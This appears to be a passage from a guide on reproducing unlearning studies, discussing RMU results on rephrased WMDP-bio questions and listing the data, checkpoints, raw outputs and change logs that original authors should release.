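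A reproducing team should state in separate sentences whether it reproduced a number and whether its evidence supports the published explanation. It can confirm the number and reject the explanation, or fail to reproduce the number and still have evidence for the explanation. In the main case, the team did not reproduce the published Hindi score but did reproduce RMU's low coverage on the original questions. Whether RMU removed the knowledge is a separate question, and the fine-tuning results are more relevant to it than the prompt results.

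### What original authors should release

Most of the work in this case would have been unnecessary if the reference authors had saved a few files in a public archive. With 25 rewordings of 1,273 questions, the complete WMDP-bio set comes to about 32,000 short prompts, which would fit easily in an ordinary code repository. The original authors of an unlearning study should release:

- Every rephrased and translated question set, in the exact form the model received it.
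- The generator's full name, instructions and settings, with the date of generation. The name matters even if the company later withdraws the model, because it tells another team which substitutes are closest.
- The unlearned checkpoints, with a checksum for each. If they are too dangerous or too large to publish, the authors should say how other researchers can request access and give the full training settings.
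- The model's raw output and the scores of all four letters for every question in every test, including the tests that did not work.
- A change log for the paper, code and data. Each entry should give the date, the reason, and the old and new figures, and say which conclusions the change affects. It should also record reproduction attempts that the authors know about, whether or not they succeeded.
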